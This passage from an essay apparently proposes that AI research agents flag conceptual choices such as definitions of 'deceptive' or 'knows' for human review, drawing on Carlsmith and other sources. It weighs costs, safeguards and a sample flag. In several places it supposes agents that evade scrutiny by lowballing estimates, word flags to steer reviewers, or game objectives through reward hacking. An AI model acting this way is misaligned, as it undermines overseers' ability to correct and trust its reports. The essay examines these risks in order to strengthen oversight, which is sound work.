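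Better automated checks can't settle the remaining choices. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which proposes a way to check research results produced by AI, explains that a check certifies a particular item, such as a proof or a computation, but no procedure can decide in general whether that item matches the author's claim. In interpretability, software can confirm that a probe reached 94% accuracy, but it can't confirm that this accuracy amounts to knowledge.

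Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives a reason to think that experiments can settle most questions in interpretability. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he classifies research by how people can evaluate it. They can check empirical research against experiments, but they can evaluate conceptual research, like much of philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it. He lists Lindsey and colleagues' work on circuits in Claude as empirical, and he is fairly optimistic about automating such research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he wouldn't class it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

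By this standard, a single paper can contain both kinds of research. Experiments showed that editing the "rabbit" items changes how Claude's line ends, but no experiment can settle whether that is enough for "planning". A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised a related objection, that Carlsmith overlooks how much ordinary science relies on conceptual progress. Carlsmith does accept in the essay that researchers have to interpret their experiments, but he adds that an interpretation often leads to further predictions they can test. An agent should run those tests first and flag only the questions they don't settle.

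A conceptual choice can change a claim without changing what anyone does. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, often with little harm, as when they disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Few people outside circuit research would act differently if the head in Pythia-160M were no longer called a "previous-token head". A developer deciding whether to trust a safety test has much more reason to care what "knows it is being tested" means.

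A minor choice can become important when other research builds on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a model isn't scheming but all share one assumption. If the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper independently halves the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that the papers share a bad definition and have no bearing on scheming, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. If each paper flagged its definition, anyone combining the results could see that the papers shared it.

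The premise that people should make or see these choices is harder to defend, because agents may become better than people at conceptual work. The evidence so far is mixed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat one-shot ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human-written ideas didn't improve their results.

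However, those agents didn't have to decide what counts as deception, because preset benchmarks determined whether a method worked. Carlsmith's later essay suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept such as honesty to an unfamiliar case, even though people may care a great deal about how it is extended. If so, an agent can't find the right definition of "deceptive" just by reasoning better than people do. Carlsmith also accepts that different people might extend a concept differently, which is a stronger reason to show readers the choice than to let one reviewer make it for everyone.

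Whether flagging conceptual choices is worth the effort depends on how many an agent flags. *Atlas* (2026) studied researchers who use agents for long projects. All the participants had difficulty making sense of the agents' output and reported often or always feeling overwhelmed by its volume. They also struggled to work out which directions an agent had abandoned and what it had assumed. These researchers would benefit from seeing an agent's main decisions, but not from a long list of minor ones.

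### Dividing the work between people and agents

Barez and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for interpretability. Automated tools would find candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations and run checks. People would define the scope, adjust the ranking, review a sample of the explanations and decide what the findings imply. People would also set the criteria for a valid explanation and correct the system as it runs. Barez and colleagues want clear rules for when the system must consult a person, such as when it finds a possible mechanism behind a safety-relevant concept.

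They add five safeguards to catch errors and deception. The last column of the table shows whether each safeguard would also expose a conceptual choice, a question they didn't ask.

| Safeguard | How it works | Would it expose a conceptual choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of a sample | Experts review a random share of explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged | Yes, if the experts look for one |
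| Consistency and causal checks | The pipeline repeats its explanations with different settings or models and tests some of them with interventions | Sometimes, if two models use a word differently |
| Adversarial tests | Auditors build mechanisms designed to fool the pipeline | Probably not |
| Error estimates | The pipeline reports its confidence, and auditors measure its errors on mechanisms people have already explained | Not if the existing explanation makes the same choice |
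| Rules for regulators | Regulators separate untested hypotheses from validated findings and don't extrapolate beyond what the pipeline can assess | Only if they also ask what the words in a finding mean |

Rules about when to ask for human review can miss conceptual choices too. Suppose an agent must alert someone whenever it finds a deceptive circuit, but it counts a circuit as deceptive only if the model states something false. It will never alert anyone to a circuit that misleads people with true statements. To prevent this, the agent would have to flag its definition of "deceptive" even when it finds no deceptive circuits.

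Williams and colleagues want philosophers to work with interpretability researchers throughout a project. They suggest that laboratories host philosophers in residence, that researchers ask philosophers to comment on drafts, and that the two fields supervise students together. They answer the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves by saying that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature. They also argue that people who aren't busy with the technical work often find it easier to question how a project frames its problem.

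A philosopher in residence couldn't read every report from a large group of agents, but could review the choices that come up repeatedly. Haklay and colleagues' agent described 143 parts of circuits using one definition of a head's function, so one flag about that definition would cover all of them.

Agents can also keep working while they wait for an answer. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which automated research continues while people evaluate it and intervene only if they find a problem. Similarly, an agent that flags a conceptual choice could adopt a provisional definition, continue its experiments and revise its wording if the reviewer disagrees. It should wait if the next step would use a lot of resources or be hard to undo, such as deleting a circuit from a model that people are already using.

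Proposals for other kinds of AI-assisted research come closer to flagging conceptual choices. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends a short record for any analysis with serious consequences. The record can cover the question, assumptions, changes of course that affected the result, omitted sources of uncertainty, who is responsible and what AI contributed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* similarly recommends that researchers keep their chosen interpretations alongside their results and record who decided what.

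Current practice falls short of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 88% had published descriptions of where people take part, but only 38% had published random seeds or records of their runs. A reader who learns that a person approved an experiment still can't tell what that person, or the agent, took "knows" to mean.

### Objections to flags

The most practical objection is that reviewers would get so many flags that they would stop reading them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that the volume of AI research may push reviewers to work quickly and miss more mistakes. Agents can reduce the number of flags by raising each choice once per project rather than once per result. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), on using AI agents to test the robustness of empirical research, suggests giving a journal's referees a small set of choices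 that materially affect the conclusion. The referees would then decide whether each alternative suits the study.

Another objection is that human experts disagree about these questions, so asking one only replaces the agent's opinion with someone else's. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. But a flag can be useful without producing agreement. If two reviewers disagree about whether knowledge has to affect behaviour, the report can give the result under both definitions. Carlsmith also thinks analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even when they disagree about big questions. Reviewers might similarly agree that two definitions are defensible and a third isn't.

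An agent should say what task its definition serves, and flag the definition for human review if it expects people to use the result for other purposes. Researchers who judge interpretability by its usefulness, as Google DeepMind's team does, might say that the task settles which definition to use. A team building a monitor does have a good reason to define "deceptive" broadly if that catches more misconduct. But a regulator who reads that a model has 40 deceptive circuits needs to know that the definition came from a team that preferred false alarms to missed cases.

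An agent may also fail to flag a choice because it hasn't noticed making it. Another AI model could look for such choices. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to extract the important assumptions from an AI-written report and the log of its queries. The model must distinguish between assumptions stated in the report, settings that appear only in the log, choices that the analysis required but left unspecified, and decisions it can't determine. It must also support its findings with exact quotations. A similar prompt could tell a model to identify what an interpretability agent meant by "function", since an agent can't assign functions to attention heads without some criterion.

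The second model may have the same blind spots, especially if its training data was much the same. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current research agents aren't good enough at locating reward hacking, in which an agent games its objective. This is a reason to keep some human review that doesn't depend on flags. If 100 of 1,000 reports omit an important choice, a random sample of 50 will contain about five of them on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. Reviewers who recognised the omissions would learn that the agents often miss choices, but would still have to find the other 95 or so.

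An agent might also notice a choice but word the flag to get the answer it prefers, which is more troubling. Carlsmith's later essay considers a very capable AI that can predict which wording of a question will lead a person to answer A and which will lead them to answer B. An agent can do something similar without intending to manipulate anyone, because training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people. For the same choice, it could ask "Should we keep the standard definition of knowledge or adopt an unusually strict one?" or "Should we say the model knows this even though it makes no difference to what the model does?", and many reviewers would probably answer the two questions differently.

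A fixed format would make this kind of steering harder. It could require the agent to give the results under each definition before it recommends one, and another agent could write the case for the alternative. Training could also help. *Aligning Autoresearch* presents methods that use simulated people to improve how agents interact with researchers, and scoring guides based on expert judgement to improve the agents' writing. But if the training rewards approval, agents may learn to write persuasive flags. It would be safer to reward agents when reviewers can correctly predict what would change under the alternative definition.

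Flagging a choice doesn't help when people can't understand it, which Carlsmith expects to happen with some questions that superintelligent systems face. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions interfaces that require agents to point out important decisions, but says such measures are likely to be insufficient because human judgement is limited. It suggests testing oversight methods on problems that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Researchers could test flags this way, by checking whether non-experts who read them come closer to the experts' judgement.

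### Four policies

A laboratory could adopt any of four policies for its agents.

| Policy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every conceptual choice | A close audit of one important result | Reviewers stop reading |
| Flag only choices that could change a decision | Routine research that people will act on | The agent has to predict how people will use its results |
| Fix definitions in advance | Repeated measurements and comparisons between models | A bad definition affects every result |
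| Report the result under every definition | A few alternatives that the same experiments can test | The number of combinations grows quickly |

Fixing definitions in advance makes it harder for an agent to report only the definitions a model meets. It also gives agents the stable target they need in projects like the search for training methods. But people can't foresee every case, as the disputed label in Pythia-160M showed. Fixing one setting also leaves the others open, so Mahale's statements still varied widely when the metric stayed the same.

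If an agent reports the result under every definition, it doesn't have to ask anyone to choose one, so flags seem unnecessary. *When AI Analysts Disagree* similarly suggests that authors run alternative analyses and publish them with the paper. If an alternative changed the conclusion, the authors would explain why it doesn't suit their study or accept that the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis. The tools in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* also split a claim when an ambiguity matters, instead of guessing which reading the author meant.

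Reporting results under every defensible definition is often the best policy when there are few alternatives. But a report with six disputed words and three defensible definitions of each would have 3⁶ = 729 versions. Some definitions, such as the stricter definitions of planning, also need their own experiments. Someone still has to choose the headline and decide which definitions are defensible enough to include.

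The policies work better together. People can set standard definitions for words that appear in many studies, such as "planning" or "deceptive", and agents can report results under other definitions when they already have the data. Agents would then flag only the remaining choices that could change a decision and any cases that don't fit a standard definition.

### When a flag is worth the reviewer's time

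A simple rule for these remaining choices comes from ordinary reasoning about expected costs, not from interpretability research. Let p be the chance that another defensible reading would change a decision, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. The agent should flag the choice if

p × L > c

The table applies the rule with invented numbers. It assumes that a review takes an expert two hours and costs $300.

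| Conceptual choice and how people will use the result | p | L | p × L | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must "knows it is being tested" involve an effect on behaviour? A developer is deciding whether to run new safety tests. | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Does a head that attends most to the previous token in 42% of texts count as a "previous-token head"? A team is exploring a small model. | 20% | $500 | $100 | No |
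| Do backup heads belong to the circuit? A reader wants to know how the model normally chooses a name. | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | No |
| Do backup heads belong to the circuit? A developer plans to delete the circuit to remove a behaviour. | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 | Yes |

The question about backup heads appears twice with different answers because whether the agent should flag it depends on what someone intends to do with the circuit. The agent therefore needs to know who will use its report. If it doesn't know, it can state the uses it has assumed.

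The rule treats each flag separately and assumes that the reviewer will get the answer right, but every additional flag leaves reviewers with less attention for the others. Suppose reviewers resolve 90% of flags correctly when they receive five a week but only 30% when they receive 50. Five of this week's choices have an expected loss of $10,000 each, and the other 45 have an expected loss of $400 each. Flagging only the five prevents $45,000 in losses and costs $1,500 in reviews. Flagging all 50 prevents $20,400 and costs $15,000. Each of the 45 minor choices passes the rule because its $400 expected loss is more than the $300 cost of a review, but flagging them reduces the net benefit from $43,500 to $5,400. A laboratory should therefore limit the number of flags and have agents send the ones with the highest expected losses first.

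The agent's estimate of p may also be wrong, and an agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set it low. A laboratory could therefore require a flag whenever the agent uses certain words, such as "deceptive" or "scheming", regardless of its estimate. Barez and colleagues' rules for calling on a person are based on what an agent finds, and this requirement would extend them to the words it uses.

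Someone also has to decide whose losses count towards L. If a company uses a circuit to explain why its software rejects job applicants, a wrong explanation may do little harm to the company and a lot to the applicants. Whether to include the applicants' losses is a normative choice, and an agent shouldn't make it without telling anyone.

### A sample flag

The example flag below is invented, as are the model, experiments and numbers in it. An agent has drafted a report headlined "The model knows it is being tested", which a safety team will use to decide whether to rely on its latest tests.

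| Part of the flag | Text |
|---|---|
| Choice | What does "knows" require in the headline? |
| Reading A: the activations distinguish tests from ordinary requests | Supported. A probe classified 910 of 1,000 test prompts as tests, and 70 of 1,000 ordinary requests with similar formatting. |
| Reading B: the model can also tell someone when it is being tested | Partly supported. When asked, the model said it was being tested on 550 of the 1,000 test prompts and 200 of the 1,000 ordinary requests. |
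| Reading C: the information also affects what the model does | No clear evidence. The model complied with 31 of 1,000 harmful test requests normally, and 34 after the agent removed the probe's direction. |
| Decision affected | Whether to rely on these tests or run a second round based on real users' requests. The current headline may lead readers to discount the tests. Under Reading C, the evidence doesn't support the headline. |
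| What more experiments could settle | Whether the information affects behaviour. The model may store it in more than one place, so removing one direction is a weak test. |
| What more experiments could not settle | Whether "knows" requires an effect on behaviour. |
| Provisional wording | "The model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary requests. We found no clear evidence that this affects its behaviour." |
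| Question for the reviewer | Should the headline use "knows"? If so, in which sense? |
| Record | The agent wrote this flag, and a second model checked it against the log. Reviewer's name, decision and reasons: |

The flag gives the evidence for each reading before the agent's preferred wording, so the reviewer can form a view first. It also separates the question another experiment could answer from the one that depends on a definition. Otherwise, a reviewer might ask for more data when the team needs a definition, or argue about definitions when the agent should test whether the information is stored elsewhere.

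The reviewer might answer that the choice makes no difference. The test of Reading C is weak, so a cautious team would run the second round of tests whichever definition it preferred. The flag would then have taken two hours of an expert's time without changing the decision. The answer is still worth recording, because the laboratory can use it to correct the agent's estimates. If an agent keeps estimating p at 30% but only one in 50 of its flags changes a decision, it is overestimating p and should send fewer flags.
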